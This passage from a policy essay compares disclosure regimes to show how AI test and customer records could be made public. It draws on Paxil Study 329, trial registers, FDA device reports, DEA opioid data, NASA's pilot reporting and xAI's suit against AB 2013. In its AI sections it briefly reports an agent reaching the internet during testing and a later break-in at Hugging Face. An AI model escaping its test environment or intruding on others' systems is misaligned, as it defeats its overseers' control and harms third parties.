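GSK replied that it had given all its paediatric studies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators, and that the 1998 paper did not express its position. If so, regulators had the results but the public did not, and officials can misjudge what to do with records that only they can see. Andrew Mosholder, a reviewer at the FDA, concluded that antidepressants raised the risk of suicidal behaviour in children, but the agency did not let him present this finding to its advisers in February 2004. Scientific American's *Antidepressants* calls this suppression. The FDA wanted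 outside experts to reclassify the cases first, and the risk was still there after they did. In October the agency ordered its strongest type of warning. Britain's regulator spent four and a half years investigating whether GSK had withheld data from it, then announced in 2008 that there would be no prosecution because the law had been too unclear.

GSK called Spitzer's charges unfounded, but began posting its paediatric Paxil studies online eight days after he sued, according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004). It settled in August for $2.5 million (Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*), less than an average day's American sales of Paxil early that year. More importantly, the settlement required a public register of GSK's trials, which Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reports had to include summaries of trials completed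 since December 2000 and of older ones likely to matter to a doctor's judgement.

Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used it to analyse all of the company's relevant paroxetine trials, published or not, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. Earlier analyses of antidepressants had relied on the trials that companies submitted for a drug's first approval.

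### The reanalysis of Study 329

A summary on a company's website is the company's own account of its trial. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to the underlying records of one such trial. It had randomly assigned 275 adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. Its protocol, the plan written beforehand, named two main outcomes. One was the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard depression measure that runs from 0 to 52, and the other was the share of patients who improved by a set amount. The company had decided in advance that a difference of 4 points on the scale would be large enough to matter.

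Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point gap between paroxetine and placebo was too small to matter to patients by the company's own standard and could easily have arisen by chance.

Nobody had falsified these scores, and the reanalysis matched the company's internal report on them. The 2001 paper reached a different conclusion by relying on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. These were the only outcomes it reported as significant. According to the internal report, staff had chosen them about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from that time confirming this but never received one.

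The timing matters because the internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. If a drug does nothing and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower, but a company that can choose its outcomes after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding a significant one to publish.

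The count of harms changed too. The 2001 paper reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five patients on paroxetine, and the internal report gave seven. The reanalysis found 11, compared with two on placebo. The company had mostly recorded such events as "emotional lability", which a doctor could easily take to mean moodiness.

These numbers are small, and another reader might classify a few cases differently. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that two of them had worked as experts for people suing over the drug. They coded events without seeing which treatment each patient had received, and published their data so that others could check. GSK did not accept that the original article was false or misleading.

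GSK provided about 77,000 pages of patient forms, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in effect only one person could use it. The team managed to review the forms of 93 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle wider charges, including that it unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped to publish a misleading article. The journal attached its first formal warning to the 2001 paper on Study 329 in September 2025. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking the paper's retraction, while the journal was still reviewing the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Researchers still have to allow for such trials. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out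 to examine how much older trials with serious data problems influence current estimates.

### Why registration has to come before the result

If the law in 1998 had only required companies to publish their trial results, an official enforcing it against GSK would have needed a list of the company's trials, and only GSK had a complete one. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether a company that published one trial ran only that trial or ran five.

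Registration gives outsiders a list of trials. A sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, files a public entry before anyone knows how the trial will turn out, so it cannot leave out the failures. The entry describes the treatment, the planned number of patients, the main outcomes and the expected end date. If the deadline for results passes and the entry has none, anyone can see that they are missing and whom to ask. The register also keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can tell whether the sponsor later changed the main outcome.

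For paroxetine, a register would have exposed the unpublished trials and the four added outcomes, but not the suicidal behaviour recorded as "emotional lability", which took patient-level records to find. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* uses Study 329 to explain how registration, summary results and patient data work together.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made it compulsory to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices and to post their results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov. It exempts Phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests in people) and small feasibility studies of devices. Results are generally due a year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome, though a sponsor can obtain a delay, for example while it seeks approval for a new product.

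The law allows a sponsor to register a trial up to 21 days after enrolling the first patient. Since 2005, however, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled, which gives researchers a strong reason to register in advance whatever the FDA does.

Some evidence suggests that this changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their outcomes, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

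### How many sponsors comply

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used the register to check whether sponsors had followed the law in 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for about 41% of the trials within the one-year deadline, and for about 64% by the time of the count. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, perhaps because companies have staff whose job is to deal with regulators.

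In the newest official count, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the rules very probably covered and whose deadline had passed. That means about 70% had reported results, up from 64% in the earlier count, but the two counts used different methods, so the improvement may not be real. The FDA also did not say what period its figure covers, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). The figure includes late results, so it does not show how many sponsors met the deadline. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed a quality check.

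The FDA can fine those who fail to report trial results up to $10,000 a day until they submit them, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The agency first sends a private warning called a pre-notice. If that fails, it sends a formal notice that gives the sponsor 30 days to act. A sponsor that ignored the formal notice for a year past that deadline could owe about $3.7 million.

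In practice the agency rarely gets that far. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The agency's list of those notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fines in July 2026. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay had received its pre-notice in March (FDA, *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*).

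The pre-notices used to be hard for outsiders to find. A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to publish them and to start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

Most trials on the register have results, even though the threatened fines have not been imposed. Publicity probably helps. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, so the institute, which is part of the University of Oxford, runs a website that names sponsors with overdue trials. Anyone can do the same by checking the register for missed deadlines. Close supervision of particular studies may help too. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*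 reports that sponsors completed the follow-up studies the FDA had requested at approval for nearly nine out of ten drugs, and published most of the results.

### Trade secrets in Europe's published reports

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for approval, not just summaries. It began doing so in October 2016, and the reports for one drug can run to thousands of pages. A company can ask to black out commercially confidential information, but it has to justify each cut, and the agency decides. Information qualifies only if it is not already public and its release would threaten the company's legitimate economic interests.

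The agency's review of the first year covered 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages. Only 0.01% of the pages contained commercial redactions, and the agency had rejected most of the redactions that companies proposed. Users must agree not to use the reports to get a rival product approved, which protects the company without hiding the results from doctors. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected a drug company's argument that officials should presume all clinical reports confidential.

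Drug companies had warned for years that clinical trial reports were full of trade secrets. But when they had to defend their proposed redactions line by line, they proposed removing very little text. Anthropic did not have to defend its cuts to METR's report before a referee, so outsiders cannot know how many would have been upheld.

The system depends on having enough staff, and the agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in 2023. The agency also has no report to publish if a drug does so badly that the company never applies for approval, which leaves the trial register as the only public sign of the tests. The FDA has been slower to open its files, but since July 2025 it has published redacted letters explaining why it rejected drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results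 public*.

### The FDA's separate store of device injuries

The FDA complains that companies hide bad results, but it also kept a very large set of them out of public view for about two decades. Medical device manufacturers must tell the agency when a product may have caused a death or serious injury, or has failed in a way that could cause one. These reports normally go into MAUDE, a public database that doctors and researchers search for warning signs.

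From the late 1990s the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead, and it put these in a separate internal database. Jewett (2019), of the nonprofit newsroom Kaiser Health News, reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions while the internal one received nearly 10,000, so a surgeon who checked the public figures would have seen less than 1% of the reports.

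The FDA argued that summaries let its staff review well-known risks efficiently, and that manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. This defence has some merit, because thousands of near-identical reports can bury a new problem. But the agency could have published the summaries and still reviewed them efficiently. It now runs another summary programme, limited to malfunctions, whose reports do appear in MAUDE.

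After the article, the FDA ended the old programme, and in June 2019 it released the data going back to 1999, covering about 5.7 million incidents. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the totals don't show how many devices were in use, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them alone. The data still showed doctors that the public count for some products had been badly wrong. The agency later tightened its rules for surgical staplers.

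The manufacturers in the programme had permission to report as they did, so better compliance would not have helped. The programme was not entirely secret, since the FDA had described it in guidance for manufacturers in 2000, but a former head of the agency told Jewett he had not known about it. Similarly, the public knows about California's internal-use summaries but cannot read them.

### How far AI tests resemble drug trials

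AI developers have the same conflict of interest that GSK had. They design the tests, hold the results and earn more if the product looks safe. A system card that describes ten tests may not show whether the developer ran ten or fifty, or whether it chose the scoring method after seeing the answers. Drug companies know much more about medicine than patients do, but the law did not treat that expertise as a reason to let them choose which results to release.

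AI developers run far more tests than drug companies do, though. A company may run a few dozen trials of a drug over ten years, while Anthropic's July review alone covered more than 140,000 test runs. Staff also run quick, informal tests all day while they build a model. A register with an entry for every run would be too long for anyone to read, so advance registration could work only for selected groups of tests.

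AI tests are also much less standardised. Psychiatrists had used the Hamilton scale for decades, so Le Noury and colleagues could compare a 1.6-point difference with an agreed threshold. An AI score can change with the instructions, the tools the model may use or the time it gets, and developers replace tests that become too easy. AI development also moves faster. In 2026 OpenAI went from testing GPT-5.6 Sol to withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in under three months, so results that arrived a year late would describe a model that few people still used.

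Drug trials are also harder to run in secret than AI tests. Hospitals take part, an ethics committee approves the plan, and patients sign consent forms, so hundreds of people outside the company may know that an unregistered trial exists. An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers, and there may be no outside witness unless the model breaks into someone else's system.

Publishing AI test records can also be more dangerous than publishing drug trial results. A transcript of a model finding an unknown flaw in hospital software might teach someone how to hurt people, whereas a report that an antidepressant failed does not. A developer would have a good reason to withhold the commands the model used, but much less reason to withhold the test's existence, its date or whether the model passed.

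## Opioid shipments and aviation safety reports: two kinds of sealed record

A trial register works because anyone can see which results are missing. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices the legal trade in addictive medicines, had a database showing how many opioid painkillers each company had shipped to each pharmacy. The agency let hardly anyone outside the government see the data, and made little use of it while overdose deaths rose. Pilots, by contrast, can report their own mistakes to an office at NASA, which removes their names and publishes much of what they describe.

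### The records the DEA already had

Manufacturers and distributors of controlled drugs must report every sale to the DEA. Opioid sales go into a database called ARCOS. Each entry gives the supplier, the buyer, the drug, the date and the number of doses. The database doesn't track drugs beyond the pharmacy or hospital, so it contains no patients' names. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies must also tell the DEA about suspicious orders, such as those that are unusually large or frequent.

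A distributor knows what it sold to a pharmacy, but not necessarily what the pharmacy bought elsewhere. The DEA could add up the purchases from every supplier. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), distributors sent almost 13 million doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone from 2006 to 2012 to the pharmacy in a West Virginia town of 406 people, or about 32,000 doses per resident. Pharmacies also serve people from other towns, but it is hard to see how that could explain so many doses.

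The DEA also received a warning in 2002, when the Justice Department's inspector general said it was putting too few resources into stopping diversion, the flow of legal drugs onto the illegal market. In 2006 the agency still had only two diversion investigators in West Virginia, and it sent no significant resources there until 2015, according to the committee's findings in DTN's *House: Opioid Oversight Lax in Rural WV* (2018). Meanwhile, between 2002 and 2013, the DEA more than quadrupled its yearly quota for how much oxycodone manufacturers could produce.

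The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the agency had been slow to respond and had not used its data systems effectively. Because some companies reported only monthly or quarterly, the DEA often waited a full year for complete figures. About 1,400 companies had to file suspicious-order reports, but the central database held reports from only eight. Most of the other reports had gone to field offices, and the DEA could not find them when the inspectors asked for them. Officials told GAO that some field offices kept the reports on paper in accordion folders.

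By 2019 the DEA was automatically comparing large purchases in each area with the area's population every quarter. This check could have picked out the West Virginia towns. But the agency did not routinely scan transactions for other signs of diversion, and it did much of its analysis only when a field office asked. Some distributors were already using algorithms to find suspicious orders in their own sales. DEA officials said they wanted to do more but needed staff, including data scientists.

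Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins University told AP that no agency both felt responsible and had the data in real time (*76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills*, 2019). Delays in the data made it harder to stop a particular shipment. They do not explain why the DEA missed a pattern that lasted for years, since year-old figures would have been enough to reveal it.

### How two newspapers opened the database

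The data reached outsiders through lawsuits. About 1,300 cities, counties and Native American tribes were suing drug manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies over the costs of the epidemic, and they subpoenaed the ARCOS data. The DEA resisted, offering two years of data instead of nine, with numbers in place of the companies' names. Judge Dan Polster, who was handling the cases in Ohio, ordered the agency to hand over the records for 2006 to 2014, first for six states and then for the whole country.

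He did so under a protective order, which limits what the parties to a lawsuit can do with evidence. The plaintiffs could use the data only for the litigation and for law enforcement, and would have to return it at the end. Even so, the data helped them find companies they had not known to sue and drop others they had sued by mistake.

The Washington Post and HD Media, which owns the Charleston Gazette-Mail in West Virginia, were not parties to the litigation, so they could not subpoena the DEA. But many of the plaintiffs were public bodies, which must answer requests under their states' public-records laws. HD Media asked a county in West Virginia for its copy of the data, and the Post asked two counties in Ohio. Neither could have done this if all the plaintiffs had been private companies.

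Polster let the newspapers join the case to argue for access, then denied them access. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that the exchange of evidence before a trial is a private process, meant in this case to help the parties prepare and settle. The newspapers appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio.

On 20 June 2019 the Sixth Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one, holding in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019) that the DEA and the companies had not shown good cause for a permanent ban on disclosure. The database consisted of the companies' own business records, with no analysis by investigators. Its newest entries were more than four years old, so the risk to competition was slight. Polster had rejected the objections about competition and law enforcement when he ordered the DEA to give the data to the plaintiffs, and the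 majority called his later change of position "bizarre". It suspected that he had wanted to use the threat of publication to encourage a settlement.

The newspapers could also point to an earlier release of part of the West Virginia data, which HD Media obtained in 2016 through a separate case brought by the state. HD Media's reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and helped prompt the House committee's investigation. Three years later, neither the DEA nor the companies could name any harm from the release. Their failure to do so is better evidence than a prediction, though the release covered only one state.

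The DEA's best argument was that if it removed the data connected with current investigations, a company might notice that its shipments were missing and guess that it was a target. The majority replied that the company had probably supplied those figures itself, so the DEA had no compelling need to hide them. That doesn't fully answer the DEA's worry, but it suggests that the agency could often publish the figures and leave no gap to notice.

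Judge Ralph Guy dissented. He thought Polster had simply weighed different interests at different times, because giving evidence to plaintiffs under restrictions is much less risky than giving it to the press. He noted that the newspapers could have asked the DEA directly under the federal Freedom of Information Act or come back after a trial. The federal request would probably have been slow, since Madel, who had requested ARCOS data that way, sued in 2013 and was still in court in 2017.

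Under the ruling, the DEA could still object to the release of particular entries related to current investigations. But Polster could not impose another blanket ban or order the plaintiffs to destroy the data or return it to the DEA when the litigation ended. He then lifted the restrictions on data up to the end of 2012. Two distributors, AmerisourceBergen and McKesson, went back to the appeals court (*In re Nat'l Prescription Opiate Litig.*, Sixth Circuit, August 2019), but by then the Post had published the data.

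### What the public learned

In *We're The Washington Post data journalists and finished a comprehensive project*, Rich, Williams and Tran report that the Post's data team sifted through almost 380 million transactions from 2006 to 2012. Manufacturers and distributors shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in those seven years, and the yearly number grew by more than half. The total does not cover every opioid, and it counts the pills that pharmacies received, which may differ from the number people took.

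California received 8.1 billion pills, the most of any state, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 76B opioid pills were distributed in US*, but that was only about 30 per person a year. Mingo County in West Virginia received 203.5 per person a year. The DEA had previously published only the weight of each drug shipped to broad postal areas, so residents could not have learned which companies had supplied their local pharmacy, or whether it was buying the high-strength tablets that people most often abuse.

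The published data also showed that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin and the company most blamed for the crisis, had made only about 3% of the pills, AP reported. Three companies selling cheaper generic versions had made 90%. Six companies had distributed three-quarters of the pills, according to PBS NewsHour's *The opioid industry fought hard to keep this database hidden*. The areas that received the most pills per person tended to have the most opioid deaths. This does not prove that the shipments caused the deaths, but it fits what investigators had found in West Virginia. The generic manufacturers replied that they had not promoted the drugs or made more than the DEA allowed.

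The ARCOS records became public without a leak because the companies had a legal duty to report and the plaintiffs had the power to demand the records. But shipments had peaked in 2011, at 12.8 billion pills, according to The Washington Post's *The opioid crisis is still very real despite fewer pain pills*, and the public didn't see the national figures until eight years later. By then the figures could help apportion blame and settlement money, but they came far too late to stop the shipments.

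The duty to report sales to the DEA therefore provided oversight only if someone at the agency read the reports and someone outside it could tell whether they were being read. Since 2018, distributors at least have been able to look up how many other companies supply a customer and how much each has sold to that customer in the past six months.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. All 92 people on board died. An air traffic controller had cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles from Dulles. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. They hit the mountainside at about 1,670 feet.

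A crew from another airline had made the same mistake in October. They landed safely, realised what they had done and told their company, which had started an anonymous reporting programme that year. According to the NTSB's official report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the airline contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its other pilots to look at the approach chart. They all read it correctly, so the company decided it did not need to recommend changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. It sent a reminder to its own crews, but TWA's pilots did not get one.

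NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the other airline as United. United had listened when its pilots warned it, but no mechanism existed for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

In December 1970 the FAA had issued a notice telling controllers that they and pilots sometimes misunderstood each other about altitudes during an approach, but cancelled it six months later. The investigators listed the FAA's failure to resolve this confusion, which it had known about for several years, as a contributing cause of the crash. Witnesses told them that pilots and controllers often kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment.

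### How NASA handles a report

The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA took it over within a year. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, explains that this put a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who enforce the rules. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and grants people who report lapses protection from penalties, while NASA receives the reports.

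A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form with their name at the top and a description of what happened. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it reveals an immediate hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can alert the organisation responsible without identifying the reporter. They may also phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip with the name on it, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study go into a public database without names.

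The protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

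A pilot cannot use the system to hide a crash. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, without removing the names. For all other reports, the FAA may not ask who was involved, and NASA may not give the FAA that information.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The resulting changes are often small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. AOPA credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

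Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a problem is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake them for valid statistics. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop does not show that flying became safer. Pilots who want protection from a penalty also have more reason to report a mistake the FAA may have noticed than one nobody saw. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to act on its alerts.

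Destroying the originals makes the promise of confidentiality believable, but nobody can check them later. This loss is tolerable in aviation because accident investigators have other evidence. After the TWA crash, they had the cockpit voice recording and the flight data, so they did not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### Which arrangement suits which AI record

The DEA concealed who had sold what to whom, which was what residents of Mingo County needed to know. NASA publishes a mistake without identifying who made it, and the mistake is usually the part that helps other pilots. A court could open the DEA's database, but even a court cannot learn from NASA who made a mistake once the original report is gone.

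The DEA's database, ARCOS, is the better starting point for AI customer records because a record of AI sales is of little use without the customer's name. ARCOS also shows that a regulator can track sales without collecting the most private information. It tracks shipments only as far as the pharmacy. An AI equivalent could record the customer's identity, the product and the amount used, but not prompts or answers. Such a record would have made the Israeli army's 64-fold increase in its use of Azure's AI services visible to an official while it was happening.

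The official might not have known how to interpret the record. A pill is a standard unit, and the DEA can compare the number of pills shipped to an area with the number of people who live there, but nobody knows how much AI a bank or a ministry ought to use. A small military customer may also matter more than a huge commercial one. Governments would also probably insist on leaving out classified work, so the record might have missed Claude's reported use in Venezuela.

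Central records would be most useful against customers who spread their activity over several suppliers. Several distributors could supply one pharmacy without knowing the total, and Anthropic similarly said that other companies had seen some of the same actors behind the distillation campaigns. But those actors used fake accounts, so a register would need identity checks. Pharmacies need a DEA registration to buy opioids, whereas almost any business can buy AI. It would be reasonable to publish records of old sales to public authorities long before records of sales to a law firm.

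NASA's system fits AI test incidents much better, particularly near misses. When OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026, apparently no one had yet been hurt, and other developers were running similar tests. A short anonymous account could have prompted them to check their own test environments two months before Anthropic began its search, and it would have been useful whichever company it came from.

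The volume of reports need not be an obstacle, even if developers had to report far more than California's law requires. NASA's analysts screen every report the agency receives, about 408 each working day. At that rate, the tens of thousands of incidents that AI companies were investigating in September would take less than a year to screen, although AI transcripts can be far longer than a pilot's account.

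Anonymity would be much harder in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of an unusual test could easily identify the company. The employer might then work out which of a handful of researchers had reported it. Even so, a neutral office with legal standing would give staff clearer rules for talking to an assessor such as METR than they have now.

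Protection from penalties would also need limits. In aviation, it covers individuals who make honest mistakes. If a developer could get it by filing a form, the company could keep running dangerous tests and report each lapse within ten days. The system would therefore have to exclude accidents and crimes, as NASA's does. Under such rules, OpenAI could have reported the internet access in May confidentially, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July would have gone to investigators with the company's name attached. Investigators would also need the original transcripts, so a developer would have to keep its logs even if the reporting office destroyed its copy of the report.

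## Courts and the limits of forced disclosure

The drug companies had long since given the DEA their opioid data when two newspapers won access to it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is contesting the duty to disclose in the first place. On 29 December 2025 it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013, a law requiring it to publish a summary of the data it uses to train its Grok models. The law does not cover safety tests or customers, but xAI's arguments could apply to almost any disclosure law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as well.

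### What AB 2013 requires

Since January 2026, a developer has had to post a summary of its training data on its website before offering a generative AI system to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). These include who supplied or owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer paid for them, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected them, and how and why it cleaned them. The law applies to companies of any size and to any system released since January 2022. It exempts military and national-security systems available only to a federal body.

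Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings might learn the name of a dataset and a range of dates to check, but the law does not clearly entitle her to a searchable list of works. xAI has posted a similarly broad summary while it challenges the requirement.

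### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing the company to publish it would destroy the secret. Trade-secret law matters more to AI developers than to many other companies. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that model weights probably do not qualify for copyright, because a mathematical process produces them, and that much of what makes one model better than another is too diffuse to patent.

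The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety test data to get approval to sell its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency use the data to assess rivals' products and publish some of it. The ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking requiring compensation. From 1978 the law stated that the agency could publish safety data, so a company that still applied had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell and was not owed compensation.

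*Monsanto* is therefore quite encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to publish safety tests, provided the law says so in advance. But AI developers do not need a licence to sell their models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend the bargain in *Monsanto* to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special privilege in the way that selling a dangerous pesticide is. No court has decided whether selling a frontier model is such a privilege.

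If a rule wipes out a property's entire economic value, courts may automatically treat the rule as a taking. Otherwise they weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no company that has won a trade secret claim under the automatic rule. Musser found only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts statute required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority accepted the argument for an automatic taking, and the other reached the same result by weighing the factors.

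xAI's claim failed at an earlier point. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for the Central District of California, refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, according to Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, but found that xAI had not shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company obviously can't describe a secret in a public filing without losing it, but xAI could have asked to file the details under seal.

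xAI replied on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That is possible, but the other leading developers' summaries give very little away. Hattingh's example is a company with a clever new method of filtering data, which could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method. xAI has a better point about timing. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024 but applied it to models released as far back as January 2022, when no law had told developers to expect it.

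*Monsanto* could also make it harder for California to publish internal-use summaries it has already received under SB 53, which exempts them from public-records requests. Developers could argue that they filed the summaries in reliance on that exemption, so new filings would be easier to publish than old ones. Musser suggests that legislators avoid promising permanent secrecy and, as the pesticide law did, provide arbitration for companies that think they deserve compensation. A court is less likely to strike down a whole statute if a company can claim money instead.

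### When the public asks the regulator

Records that a company files confidentially with the government can still become public if people can request them. Under federal law this risk is now fairly small, because *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) made the exemption for business information easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

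Most AI test records and customer lists would meet that standard easily. If Congress created a federal register of AI sales and said nothing about publication, a newspaper would probably get very little of it. Since 2016 federal agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record, which the newspaper could contest. But a statute that names the items to be published would get them released much more reliably than a lawsuit over an exemption.

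### Forced reports and free speech

xAI's second main claim is that AB 2013 compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this. Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, and lets the government require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

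California says its law requires factual product disclosures that help people compare AI systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compares the summaries to ingredient lists and notes that xAI's own lawyers made the same comparison in their trade secret argument. xAI also objects that it has no commercial reason to publish the information, but that is true of most compulsory disclosures, including cigarette warnings.

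The case that most helps xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which Musk's social network won. Another California law had required social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would then publish the reports. Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports went to an official first. The company's existing rules for users might count as commercial speech, but the state was also demanding its opinions on politically charged subjects.

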